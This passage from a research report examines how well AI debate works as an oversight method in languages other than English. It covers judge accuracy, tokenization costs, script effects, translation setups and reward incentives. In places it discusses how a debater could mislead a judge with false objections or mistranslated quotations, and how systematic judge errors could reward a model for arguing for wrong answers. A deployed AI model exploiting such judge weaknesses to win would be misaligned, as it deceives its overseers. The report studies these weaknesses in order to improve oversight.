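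Human annotation gave only weak support for treating the score as a measure of repetition. Annotators labelled 200 pairs of English or Chinese arguments, and their labels had a correlation of 0.195 with the score. They found substantive repetition at an estimated rate of 21.1% in English and 17.4% in Chinese, which is not a significant difference. Lai then used the labels to estimate how often arguments with a given score are repetitive, and applied that to all the debates. The resulting estimates were 18.4% in English and 23.7% in Chinese, a significant difference of 5.3 points, but they assume that arguments with the same score are equally likely to be repetitive in either language.

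Another of Lai's checks casts doubt on that assumption. Because a rebuttal often resembles the claim it attacks, an AI model sorted 200 pairs of highly similar arguments by how the later argument related to the earlier one. Redundant restatements made up 40% of the pairs in English and 17% in Chinese, while rebuttals made up 28% and 42%. Pairs this similar accounted for 6.3% of arguments in English and 13.7% in Chinese. Multiplying the figures suggests that these restatements made up about 2.5% of all arguments in English and 2.3% in Chinese, while the rebuttals made up 1.8% and 5.8%. The extra similarity in Chinese could therefore mean that debaters were answering each other more closely. The estimate is rough because a person checked only 20 of the 200 labels.

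Gemini 3.5 Flash, which took no part in the debates, scored the quality of the English and Chinese debates from 1 to 10. Among debates on the same motion, an increase of 0.01 in similarity was associated with scores 0.16 points lower for argument development and 0.10 points lower for final argument quality. The judge also scored Chinese debates 0.25 points lower than English ones for engagement, or how well speakers addressed the other side. This contradicts the higher share of rebuttals in the Chinese debates, but a single AI judge may grade Chinese more harshly.

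Lai then told the debaters to introduce at least one new argument, example or other consideration in each turn. Similarity fell in all six languages, but the gap between Chinese and English did not narrow significantly. The table shows the instruction's effect in those two languages.

| Measure | Change in English | Change in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to earlier arguments | −0.023 | −0.020 |
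| Development of arguments | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Engagement with the other side | +0.70 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Final quality of arguments | +0.76 | +0.27 (not significant) |

Engagement and final quality improved significantly more in English than in Chinese. A constant bias against Chinese in the judge's scores would not explain this, because each gain is measured within one language. This is the best available evidence that AI debaters may be worse at improving their rebuttals in languages other than English, but it comes from one prompt, one AI judge and one pair of languages.

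The motions had no correct answers and the experiment had no consultancy condition, so it measured neither accuracy nor the debate advantage. Lai chose six well-supported languages, and no low-resource ones, to reduce the risk that poor language skills would explain the results.

### The content of arguments can change too

Saeed and colleagues found that the language of a prompt can change whom a debate is about. In their test, DebateBias-8K, one model writes both sides of a debate between a reformer and a traditionalist. It first assigns each speaker to one of five groups: Western, Arab, Indian, South Asian or African. The prompts describe the traditionalist as coming from a "stereotyped" region. The four models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, are now old.

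In debates about supposed backwardness, GPT-4o gave Africans the stereotyped role 58.4% of the time in English and 77.3% of the time in Nigerian Pidgin. In debates about religion, Llama-3 gave the role to Arabs 94.8% of the time in English, but in Hindi it gave the role to Indians 62.1% of the time. In debates about backwardness, DeepSeek most often gave the role to Arabs in English and to Africans in Swahili.

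The researchers conclude that bias grows in lower-resource languages, but their results show more clearly that the language changes which groups are stereotyped. In debates about terrorism, for example, DeepSeek gave Arabs the stereotyped role 99.2% of the time in English but 87.3% in Swahili. Translation errors probably don't explain the change in Nigerian Pidgin, because prompts translated back into English almost exactly matched the originals.

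The test has no judge and forces the model to assign a stereotyped role, so it is weak evidence of how often stereotypes would appear in a debate over facts. But it does show that the same assignment can produce different content in different languages. If a false answer fits a stereotype that a model associates with Hindi, the model may argue for it more readily in Hindi than in English.

### When a model's answer depends on the language

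Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that models argue more persuasively for what they already believe. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and took each model's most frequent answer over five runs as its belief. The models then debated one another before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four had higher Elo ratings, which measure success against opponents, when they argued for their own beliefs. Consultants were also more persuasive when they believed what they were arguing.

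However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without seeing a debate, it rated those that contradicted the debating model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the other side. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one does not hold may require more elaborate arguments, as lying does for people.

The judge's own opinions may explain part of the persuasive advantage. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, whoever was arguing for it. If AI models share many opinions, a debater defending its own belief will often be defending the judge's as well.

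Models can also change their answers when a question is reworded. Carro and colleagues discarded 155 of their initial 300 questions because at least one model did this. They did not compare languages, but translation changes the wording more than paraphrasing does. Models' accuracy on factual questions differs between languages, which shows that their answers sometimes change with the language.

Suppose a model gives the right answer in English and the wrong one in Swahili. In English, the debater assigned the right answer also believes it. In Swahili, its opponent has that benefit. The effect on the debate advantage depends on how often this happens. If *b* is the share of questions that the debating model answers correctly on its own, then

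A(L) = b × A₁ + (1 − b) × A₀

where A₁ is the debate advantage on the questions the model gets right and A₀ is the advantage on those it gets wrong. As an invented example, let A₁ be 14 points and A₀ be −6 points in both languages. A model that is right 90% of the time in English and 60% in another language would have a debate advantage of 12 points in English and 6 in the other language.

The drop would be much smaller with current frontier models. If *b* fell from 90% to 89%, roughly the change for Claude Fable 5.2 in Yoruba in the earlier example, the advantage would shrink by 0.2 points. A fall to 78%, like Claude Haiku 5.5's, would shrink it by 2.4 points.

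The advantage could also stay the same or grow, because false beliefs make consultants as well as debaters more persuasive when they are wrong. If this lowers accuracy as much in consultancy as in debate, A₁ and A₀ are equal and *b* does not affect the advantage. Experimenters could test this by asking the debating model each question directly in every language, then reporting the debate advantage separately for the questions it answers correctly and incorrectly.

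## Is scarce training data or the script to blame?

Scarce training data fits the known losses of accuracy better than script does. Models often do worse when a language usually written in a non-Latin script appears in Latin letters, probably because they were trained on less of it in that form. But script can cause problems too. Some models split non-Latin text into many more pieces than English, and models recall a fact less reliably when the question is in a different script from the text they learned it from. This evidence comes from exams, agent tasks and the grading of short texts, not from debates with a consultancy baseline, so any conclusion about the debate advantage is an inference.

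### What each explanation predicts

The table sorts eight languages by data and script. Khmer is low-resource in Han and colleagues' classification, and the others follow Singh and colleagues.

| | Latin script | Non-Latin script |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | English, Spanish: no loss under either explanation | Chinese, Japanese: loss only if script is the cause |
| Low-resource | Swahili, Yoruba: loss only if scarce data is the cause | Amharic, Khmer: loss under either explanation |

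The training-data and script explanations lead to different predictions for only two pairs of languages, Swahili and Yoruba, and Chinese and Japanese, so only results in those languages can help tell the explanations apart. The predictions are about accuracy itself, not debate's advantage.

Some results from earlier sections suggest that scarce training data is to blame. KC's small judge lost about 15 points in Swahili and none in Hindi, and the judges that Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested did worst in Swahili and Yoruba. But those judges also did worse in Asian languages than in European ones, and Lai's debates differed consistently from English only in Chinese, so script may also have an effect.

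### How script changes the number of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary that developers build from sample text before training. Common English words become single tokens, while rarer text breaks into fragments, sometimes as small as single bytes, the units in which computers store text.

The English sentence "The patrol has left" takes up 19 bytes. A Bengali version, "টহল দল চলে গেছে", takes up 39 because each Bengali letter or vowel sign needs three bytes. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025) measured averages of 4.4 to 4.9 bytes per token in English and, with three of four tokenizers, 2.2 to 2.6 in Bengali. At those rates, the English sentence needs about 4 tokens, roughly one per word, and the Bengali sentence needs 15 to 18, each covering less than one letter on average.

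The tokenizer matters as much as the script. For the same Bengali text, Bhowmik and colleagues counted 7.9 tokens per word with the Llama 3 tokenizer and 4.0 with Mistral's Tekken. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares translations of the same sentences and finds that Hindi needs 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, but only 1.57 times with GPT-4o's.

Latin letters do not guarantee a low token count either. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) translated 120 short texts about programming errors into five languages. The table gives each language's token count relative to English and how much English-equivalent content fits within a 128,000-token limit.

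| Language | Script | GPT-4o tokenizer | Qwen2.5 tokenizer | Content that fits (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 89,000 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 82,000 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 1.72 | 4.86 | 74,000 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 61,000 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2.37 | 3.18 | 54,000 |

Yoruba has the highest ratio with GPT-4o's tokenizer, possibly because the tokenizer's vocabulary covers Yoruba's tone marks and dotted letters poorly. The Yoruba figure is less certain than the Bengali and Hindi ones because speakers reviewed only the translations into those two languages. Among the 13 mostly well-resourced languages in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), Basque and Polish, both written in Latin letters, need the most tokens per sentence and Chinese needs the fewest.

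Script makes a larger difference where text is scarce. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that, among languages with few speakers, those with Latin scripts need relatively few tokens, while those with other scripts need far more. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) compares tokens per word with English and reports ratios of 1.54 for Swahili and 7.36 for Amharic with GPT-5's tokenizer. With Gemma 4's, the Amharic ratio drops to 2.47. These ratios probably overstate the extra tokens in a whole Amharic text, because one Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English.

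### What extra tokens could do to a debate

Suppose experimenters limit each turn to 200 tokens, enough for about 150 English words. A Hindi debater could say the equivalent of only 35 English words with Qwen2.5's tokenizer, and nearly 100 with GPT-4o's. The same limit would constrain a consultant, but it might harm debate more if rebuttals need more room than the claims they answer.

Long source texts are a bigger risk than long transcripts. A 6,000-word English story takes about 7,800 tokens, and its Hindi translation would take about 35,000 with Qwen2.5's tokenizer. Debaters and consultants that can read only 32,000 tokens would miss the end of the story, perhaps including the line needed to answer the question. The judge could still read the whole debate, since a 900-word debate takes only about 5,200 tokens in Hindi.

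Truncation has already affected one multilingual benchmark, *OmnilingualGAIA2*. Even with a limit of 131,000 tokens, some open-weight agents ran out of space in up to 20% of runs in Chinese, 34% in Japanese and 44% in Hindi. The researchers raised the limit for the runs that failed for this reason and scored them again. Otherwise, the effect of the limit would have looked like a weakness in languages with non-Latin scripts.

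Extra tokens also cost money. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* reports that Qwen2.5 uses 4.43 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English. At the same price per token, Hindi debates with that ratio would cost over four times as much as English ones. Researchers on a fixed budget would have to run fewer of them, in an experiment that already needs thousands of judgments.

Counting words instead of tokens does not solve the problem. Chinese and Thai writers do not put spaces between words, so a program that counts spaces could treat a whole argument as one word and never enforce a 150-word limit. *FineWeb2* (2025) used language-specific programs to find word boundaries when building a large collection of web text. Even accurate word counts are not equivalent across languages. The single Swahili word "ninakupenda", for example, means "I love you". A fairer method is to translate a sample of arguments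 and set each language's limit so that it allows the same amount of content.

### Do extra tokens make models less accurate?

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, compared tokens per word with exam accuracy across 16 African languages, using ten models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, but only 12 of these trends remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. A shortage of training text could produce the same pattern even if splitting words into more tokens did no harm, because it leads to both poor coverage in the tokenizer's vocabulary and poor knowledge in the model. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these effects.

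Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between token ratios and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages. Swahili and Wolof both use Latin letters and have nearly the same ratio, 1.54 and 1.52, yet GPT-4o scored 74.4% in Swahili and 37.0% in Wolof. It scored 59.3% in Amharic, which has a far higher ratio. Somide attributes the differences to the amount of training text but did not measure that amount directly. Amharic was the only language in the comparison with a non-Latin script, so the results are little evidence about such scripts in general.

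Bhowmik and colleagues found only a weak association (−0.23) between token fragmentation and scores for Bengali and English. So although a high token count is a clear practical problem, on present evidence it is a poor explanation for low accuracy.

### A judge and its agents in the same languages

*OmnilingualGAIA2* (August 2026) has evidence on both judging and acting. Its agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps, and an AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, checks the messages they write. To test the judge, the researchers took English records of agents' work that people had marked as passes or failures, translated them into ten languages and had the judge mark the translations. They measured its agreement with the human marks by Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two raters.

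The table covers seven of the eleven languages. The number of disagreements is calculated from the published kappas and pass rates. The last two columns give the share of tasks that each agent solved at least once in three attempts, averaged over four kinds of task.

| Language | Judge's kappa | Disagreements in 153 records | GPT-5.4 as agent | Claude Opus 4.7 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.971 | 2 | 68% | 83% |
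| Chinese | 0.971 | 2 | 54% | 71% |
| Japanese | 0.957 | 3 | 51% | 69% |
| Spanish | 0.914 | 6 | 60% | 79% |
| Hindi | 0.901 | 7 | 56% | 73% |
| German | 0.887 | 8 | 61% | 71% |
| Turkish | 0.886 | 8 | 60% | 75% |

The judge's agreement fell most in Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet, and did not fall at all in Chinese. The researchers count Chinese, Japanese and Hindi among the strongest languages, but Hindi ranked below Spanish and the other three Romance languages. Chinese and Turkish differ by only six verdicts, too few for a reliable ranking.

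The human marks also came from the English records. If a translation turned a good message into a bad one, a judge that rated it bad would be counted as wrong. None of the languages has as little training data as Yoruba or Amharic, so the test can show only that a non-Latin script need not make a judge worse when data is plentiful.

The agents' results followed a different pattern from the judge's. GPT-5.4 solved the fewest tasks in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, as one would expect if script were the cause, but Claude Opus 4.7 did about as badly in German as in Chinese. The researchers trace part of the drop in the three languages with non-Latin scripts to agents using their tools without accounting for the different forms a name can take. A debater searching a Hindi story for a character with an English name could make the same mistake.

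### The same language in two scripts

Languages written in two scripts allow a more direct test. In *TUMLU* (2025), a set of exam questions in Turkic languages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.7% on Kazakh questions in Cyrillic and 78.0% on the same questions in Latin letters. Gemma 2 27B scored 58.5% and 46.3%. Almost all Kazakh web text is in Cyrillic. *FineWeb2* contains 1.8 billion Kazakh words in Cyrillic and none in Latin letters. Uzbek has plenty of text in both scripts, and its score differences were small, with neither script consistently ahead.

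The pattern suggests that models do best in the script that appears most in their training data. Uyghur is a partial exception. It is usually written in Arabic script, but Llama 3.1 70B scored 28.5% in Arabic script and 41.3% in Latin, while GPT-4o did about equally well in both.

*Script Gap* (2025) reports a similar penalty for writing Indian languages in Latin letters. Five models assessed the same health messages in both scripts and scored 5.4 points lower on average in Latin letters.

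These comparisons change the script and the amount of familiar text together. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) comes closer to changing only the script, by training separate models on the same text in its native script and in Latin letters. For single-language models, Latin letters lowered average performance by only 0.5% or 1.3%, depending on the conversion method. This is good evidence that script matters little when the training text is the same, although these models classify text and could not have taken part in a debate.

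### Recalling facts across scripts

The best evidence for a separate effect of script concerns factual memory. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, gave five reasoning models questions about local facts that probably appear in only one or a few languages of the training data. An example is a question in English about a Serbian monastery. They then fitted a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant:

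chance of a correct answer = constant + model + source language + b × reading score + s × same script + other terms

The source language is the one in which the fact is common. The reading score is the model's accuracy on a test that is in the language of the question and supplies all the necessary information. It stands in for general ability in that language, which depends partly on training data. The other terms indicate whether the source language and the question's language are the same or belong to the same family.

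On the two sets of questions, *b* was 1.00 and 0.94, and *s* was 0.121 and 0.133. If a model's reading score fell from 90% to 75%, its expected accuracy would fall by about 15 points. If the question was also in a different script from the source language, accuracy would fall by another 12 or 13 points. Language family made no significant difference.

In a follow-up experiment, Bandarkar and colleagues started a model's private reasoning with the main name from the question, written in its original script. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 on the others. Failure to recognise names therefore explains only a small part of the loss. Rare names are also hard to translate between scripts, so faulty questions may have inflated the regression estimate.

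The penalty comes from a mismatch of scripts, so it can also affect questions in English. It should matter little when debaters have the source text in front of them. In a Hindi debate about scientific claims, where most of the evidence is in English, the debaters and the judge might all recall less. The judge might then depend more on the debaters, so the debate advantage could grow or shrink.

Studies of models' internal workings have not settled how separately models process different scripts. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) finds that the processing is largely separate, even when models perform almost equally well in each script. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), however, cites work in which the same sentence written in two scripts activated largely overlapping features.

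### Other causes

Grammar can affect an agent's behavior regardless of script. In one *OmnilingualGAIA2* task, a user with two American contacts asked the agent to delete "my contact from the US". In English, where "contact" is singular, Claude Opus 4.7 asked which one to delete. In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, where nouns need no article or plural ending, it deleted both. Indonesian uses Latin letters, so distance from English grammar explains the difference better than script does.

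Poor translation is a well-supported cause. The researchers attributed 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap between English and the other languages to the model's own failures, 35% to translation defects and 10% to faulty grading. In several languages, for example, the "titles" of events became job titles, so the agent searched for the wrong thing.

Dialect and culture can lower accuracy in any of the four groups. *CyrillicQA* (2026) cites studies in which models handled some English dialects worse than standard English, even though the script was the same. The culture-dependent questions that Singh and colleagues found in MMLU are another example.

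The grading method can even reverse a gap between languages. When Bhowmik and colleagues accepted only answers in a fixed format, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.8% in English and 63.8% in Bengali. The model broke the format more often in English. When an AI judge graded the answers by meaning instead, it scored 93.5% in English and 87.9% in Bengali.

Testing debate in Serbian would better separate the effect of script from that of scarce training data. According to *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), people use the language's Latin and Cyrillic alphabets about equally often, so models have probably seen similar amounts of both. Researchers could run debate and consultancy on the same Serbian questions in each alphabet, with length limits that allow the same content. A difference in the debate advantage between alphabets would then point to script, because the language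 and questions would be the same.

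## Does translating the debate into English close the gap?

Translating text into English narrows the gap between English and other languages, but it did not close the gap in a large test published in October 2026, in which models sorted short requests into categories. Apparently nobody has compared debate with consultancy before and after translation, so we can only infer how translation would affect the debate advantage. It could help because AI judges tend to be most accurate in English, as all four of Yin's judges were, but the judge would then have to rely on a translation of the evidence.

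### One line in four arrangements

Indonesian has two words for "we". "Kita" includes the listener and "kami" excludes them. In an invented story, a captain tells the ship's engineer, "Kami berangkat besok", which means the captain and others are leaving tomorrow without the engineer. The judge, who can't see the story, must decide whether the captain plans to take the engineer along. The right answer is no. A translator would normally write "We leave tomorrow", which is correct English but suggests the answer is yes.

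| Arrangement | Debaters write in | Judge reads | What the translator handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything local | Indonesian | Indonesian | Nothing |
| English debate | English | English | The question, and sometimes the story |
| Translated transcript | Indonesian | English | The finished debate |
| Debate translated for a local judge | English | Indonesian | The question and the finished debate |

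If everything stays in Indonesian, no translator can introduce an error. The debater for the wrong answer may quote the line as proof that the two will leave together, but the opponent only has to point to "kami". A program can check the quotation against the story word for word. But staying in Indonesian doesn't help a debater who argues badly in the language or a judge who misses the importance of one word.

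An English debate lets both the debaters and the judge work in the language they usually handle best. But if the debaters read only an English translation of the story, all they see is "We leave tomorrow." The debater for the wrong answer can quote that line, the program will confirm that it matches the translation, and the opponent can't know that anything is missing. If the debaters read the original story and argue about it in English, the debater for the right answer can quote "Kami berangkat besok" and explain that "kami" excludes the listener. A judge who knows no Indonesian still can't tell whether that explanation is true, and the opponent may deny it.

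Translating the finished transcript helps a judge who reads English better than Indonesian, and the debaters can still quote the story directly. It does not help debaters who are weak in Indonesian, and every sentence they write has to be translated. Rebuttals about wording are especially likely to lose their meaning. "The captain says 'kami', not 'kita'" could become "The captain says 'we', not 'we'". A careful translator would keep the Indonesian words and explain them.

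The translator also has to treat both sides alike. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that many AI judges favour the English answer when a comparison mixes languages. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges also favour machine-translated text over human-written text, most strongly in low-resource languages. Translating one debater's quotations but leaving the other's in the original language could therefore bias the verdict.

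Translating an English debate for a local human judge lets the debaters work in their best language and the judge draw on knowledge of the country. But if the judge reads the debate in a low-resource language, the translation runs in the harder direction, from English into that language. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), human raters gave the strongest existing systems an average of 2.69 for translating out of low-resource languages into better-resourced ones, and only 1.61 for the reverse. A new system designed for 1,600 languages narrowed the gap, scoring 3.26 and 2.99 respectively.

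In the example, the translator has to choose a pronoun when turning "We leave tomorrow" back into Indonesian. "Kita berangkat besok" would be a natural choice, but the judge would then read a false quotation that settles the question incorrectly. Copying quotations from the original story avoids this. The judge would see "kami" and might notice what the debaters missed.

Translation errors may affect debate and consultancy differently. A consultant defending the wrong answer can rely on a mistranslated sentence with nobody to object. In a debate, an opponent who has read the original can point out the error, so translation could increase debate's advantage. But if translation mainly garbles rebuttals, it could reduce that advantage.

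### What translation gained in 51 languages

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, gave three commercial models 1,000 short voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The models sorted the requests into 59 categories, such as setting an alarm, and gave each category a probability. The researchers assumed that a developer would let the model act alone if its top probability was at least 0.9 and would pass other requests to a person. When a user asked for the time, gpt-6-luna chose the right category in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English request would have received an automatic answer.

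Yao and colleagues' main measure covers only requests that a model classified correctly in both English and the other language. If the model acts on 400 of 500 such requests in English and 300 of them in Swahili, the gap is 20 percentage points. They averaged this gap over the 50 other languages, had GPT-5.4 mini translate the requests into English, and measured the gap again.

The other measure holds the error rate constant instead of the threshold. The researchers used half of the requests to set a separate threshold for each language, so that a model would be wrong on about 5% of the requests it acted on. They then measured the share of the remaining requests that the model acted on. English's lead is the share in English minus the average share in the other languages.

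| Model | Gap in correct answers acted on, threshold 0.9: before → after translation | English's lead at a 5% error target: before → after translation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 11.2 → 0.8 | 17.3 → 13.7 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 11.7 → 1.0 | 18.0 → 6.7 |
| Perplexity Decider | 8.6 → 1.4 | 18.9 → 10.8 |

The results probably differ because the main measure leaves out wrong answers. If a translation changes what a request means, the model may be confident and wrong. At the 0.9 threshold, for example, the error rate among the Swahili requests that gpt-6-luna acted on rose from 5.8% to 7.1% after translation. Keeping such mistakes to 5% requires a stricter threshold, which also holds back correct answers. At the 5% target, gpt-6-luna's improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

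The test may overstate the benefit of translation, because the requests were originally in English and 18.4% of the translations restored the original wording. But translation still narrowed the main gap when the researchers excluded those cases. They also tested requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages. Among requests classified correctly in both versions, the models acted on the human English translation 25.0 to 33.4 points more often than on the original.

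Neither measure shows how often a judge picks the right answer after a debate. Plain accuracy is closer to that. It was about 4 to 8 points lower in the other languages than in English before translation, and 2 to 3 points lower after. But the task was classifying one-line requests, which is much easier than following three rounds of argument, where one mistranslated word can undo a rebuttal.

### When the judge has evidence to read

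Fact-checking is somewhat closer to debate, because the model has to weigh a claim against evidence. Shah (2026) tested two small, older models on this task in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*. Translating claims into English raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 24.7% to 64.2% for Greek and from 17.9% to 50.5% for Romanian, compared with 80.0% on English claims. Qwen 2.5 7B gained only 4 to 8 points. However, each language had its own claims, and the accuracy scores covered only false ones, so a model that called every claim false would have scored perfectly.

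Shah also damaged the evidence on purpose. Deleting some of the sentences most relevant to a claim reduced Llama's accuracy in English from 80.0% to 55.8%, but changing details in such sentences reduced it to 22.1%. A mistranslated quotation may similarly reduce accuracy more than a missing one.

Translation into a major language other than English can help too, if it is good enough. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) had Jev, a commercial model that returns labels with probabilities, identify the sentiment or emotion of sentences in Indonesian regional languages. Native speakers had translated these sentences from Indonesian, and giving Jev the originals raised accuracy by up to 37.2 points. Machine translation into Indonesian lowered accuracy in 6 of 13 cases. The exception was Buginese, where it added 11.7 points. Both Jev and the translation system were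 weakest in that language.

A strong judge may gain little from translation. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) report in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* that when GPT-6.1 checked exam answers, it gave the same verdict in other languages as in English 97.8% of the time.

### A judge with an English answer to compare

Another way to use English is to leave the answers in the local language and give the judge an English reference answer. Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gained in Translation* while training a 7-billion-parameter model to reason in 18 languages. The model wrote several answers to a mathematics problem in Swahili, for example. GPT-4o-mini then compared the answers in pairs and chose the one closer in meaning to an English reference solution hidden from the model being trained. The judge's task was closer to checking a translation than to judging mathematics in Swahili.

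With the reference, the judge preferred a fully correct answer to a fully incorrect one 85.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% without it. When both final answers were wrong but only one had sound reasoning, the judge found the sound one 59.9% of the time instead of 46.5%. But when both final answers were right, the reference lowered the judge's accuracy at spotting bad reasoning from 81.1% to 77.2%.

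Training with the reference improved the model's average accuracy only slightly, to 64.6% compared with 63.5% for training without it. The clearest gains were in mathematics. The training also rewarded correct final answers directly, so the judge supplied only part of the training signal.

A judge overseeing hard questions cannot rely on having an English reference solution. Sutawika and colleagues used competition problems with known answers, and they note that a stronger model could write reference solutions. But debate is meant for questions where the judge has neither a known answer nor a reference solution. If a reliable English answer existed, the judge could compare each debater's answer with it and would hardly need the debate. If the model being overseen wrote the reference, the judge would reward agreement with that model, even when it was wrong. An English translation of the source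 text is a more realistic aid because it helps the judge with the language without supplying the answer.

The same researchers also had a 7-billion-parameter model translate questions into English before answering them. Its accuracy rose from 52.1% to 60.1% on one mathematics test but fell from 56.8% to 48.1% on reading comprehension, which is closer to a debate about a story.

### Who checks the translator?

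A common check is to translate the text back and look for differences. It would miss the error in the example, because "kami" and "kita" both translate back to "we".

AI checkers can miss such errors too. For the *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), contributors submitted 3,456 examples that most leading systems mistranslated, with rules describing the mistakes to look for. Six AI models rated the overall quality of translations for a subset of the examples, and all six rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones, even though Gemini satisfied the rules on only 37% to 44% of the examples, depending on which model checked them.

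Bilingual raters also saw a larger difference between human translations and Gemini's when they knew what to look for. Before seeing the rules, they gave the human translations 81.4 out of 100 and Gemini's 77.0. Afterward, the scores were 90.8 and 68.1.

Human checkers often disagree about where the errors in a translation are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared the passages that different annotators marked as wrong in German and English translations. Agreement between people was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and agreement between AI models and people was 0.39 to 0.44. In a wider set of languages, people had particular trouble agreeing on low-resource ones, where a debate would most need a reliable checker.

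Letting debaters contest a translation could help, because a debater hurt by an error has a reason to find it. AI translators satisfied the rules on 7.2% of the benchmark's examples on average, compared with 12.9% when they wrote their own rules first and 89.8% when they saw the human rules. Even a model that would not have noticed a mistake itself can therefore often avoid it once someone names it, as a debater would by objecting that "Kami excludes the engineer."

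But the people who wrote the rules knew the correct translation, and other contributors reviewed their work. A debater assigned the wrong answer could make an equally specific false objection, such as claiming that "kami" includes the engineer in the captain's dialect. The judge would then also have to settle a dispute about a language it may not be able to read.

Some older evidence suggests that models can argue usefully about translation. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), two copies of GPT-3.5 debated how to translate Chinese sentences, and a third chose the result. Debate raised human ratings from 3.14 to 3.78 out of 5 on sentences with ambiguous words, such as one that literally describes eating up an enemy division but means destroying it. In *M-MAD* (2024), models debated the errors in a translation, and the results were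 more reliable when each debate covered only one kind of error. Both findings favour limiting a challenge to one disputed phrase, which an independent bilingual reader could then rule on without knowing which answer would benefit.

### Should English be the working language?

Translating the debate into English makes the most sense when the judge is weak in the local language, a good translator is available and the answer does not depend on exact wording, as in most mathematics. If every debate were in English, developers would need to test only one set of instructions and one judge, and researchers who read English could inspect every transcript. English debates also use fewer tokens than debates in many other languages.

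English is a poorer choice for the debate when the evidence is in a local language. The meaning of a Hindi contract or a Swahili news report may depend on a word with no exact English equivalent, and an English summary can hide the dispute over that word. Debaters need the original text whatever language they argue in, and the judge needs at least the original wording of the quotations.

Some questions can also lose useful clues in translation. For *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions, and models must infer the place from vocabulary, idioms and institutions. An English translation may keep the institutions but lose the vocabulary and idioms. *No One Fits All* (2026) cites studies in which translation failed on tasks that depend on cultural knowledge, and reports that whether translating works better than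 answering directly depends partly on how much data a language has.

Human judges who do not read English would depend on the translator for everything except the original quotations. Replacing them with judges who read English would remove that dependence but could exclude the people who best understand the local sources.

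## What follows for overseeing models used in many languages?

Developers could use debate during training, when the judge's verdicts become rewards that change the model, or after deployment, when the verdicts decide which of the model's answers to accept. If the judge is less accurate in Swahili, using debate after deployment would let through more wrong answers in that language. During training, the judge's errors could also make the model less honest, and this might affect its answers in other languages too.

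### How judge accuracy becomes a reward

Suppose a debater earns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the judge picks the right answer with probability *p*, the debater arguing for that answer earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

and its opponent earns the same amount with a minus sign. At 80% accuracy, honesty earns 0.60. At 65%, it earns 0.30.

The same calculation works for consultancy if the consultant earns +1 when the judge accepts its answer and −1 otherwise. The table uses the invented accuracies from the first section. "Incentive" means the average reward for arguing for the right answer minus the average reward for arguing for the wrong one.

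| Invented example | English | Language L |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under debate | 80% | 65% |
| Average reward for the honest debater | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Incentive under debate | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy under consultancy | 68% | 59% |
| Incentive under consultancy | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Extra incentive from debate | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The extra incentive is always four times the debate advantage, so a 6-point advantage adds half as much incentive in training as a 12-point one.

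If the judge's errors are random, the honest debater's average reward in language L is still positive, but it is half as large as in English and individual results vary more. Measuring it with the same relative precision therefore takes about 5.7 times as many debates as in English. A developer can compensate by running more debates, as long as the judge's accuracy stays above 50%.

More debates do not help with systematic errors. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, perhaps because it always misreads the same grammatical construction. Its overall accuracy is again 65%, but on the remaining quarter an honest debater receives an average reward of −0.60. Training then rewards the model for arguing for wrong answers on those questions, and more debates reinforce that behavior.

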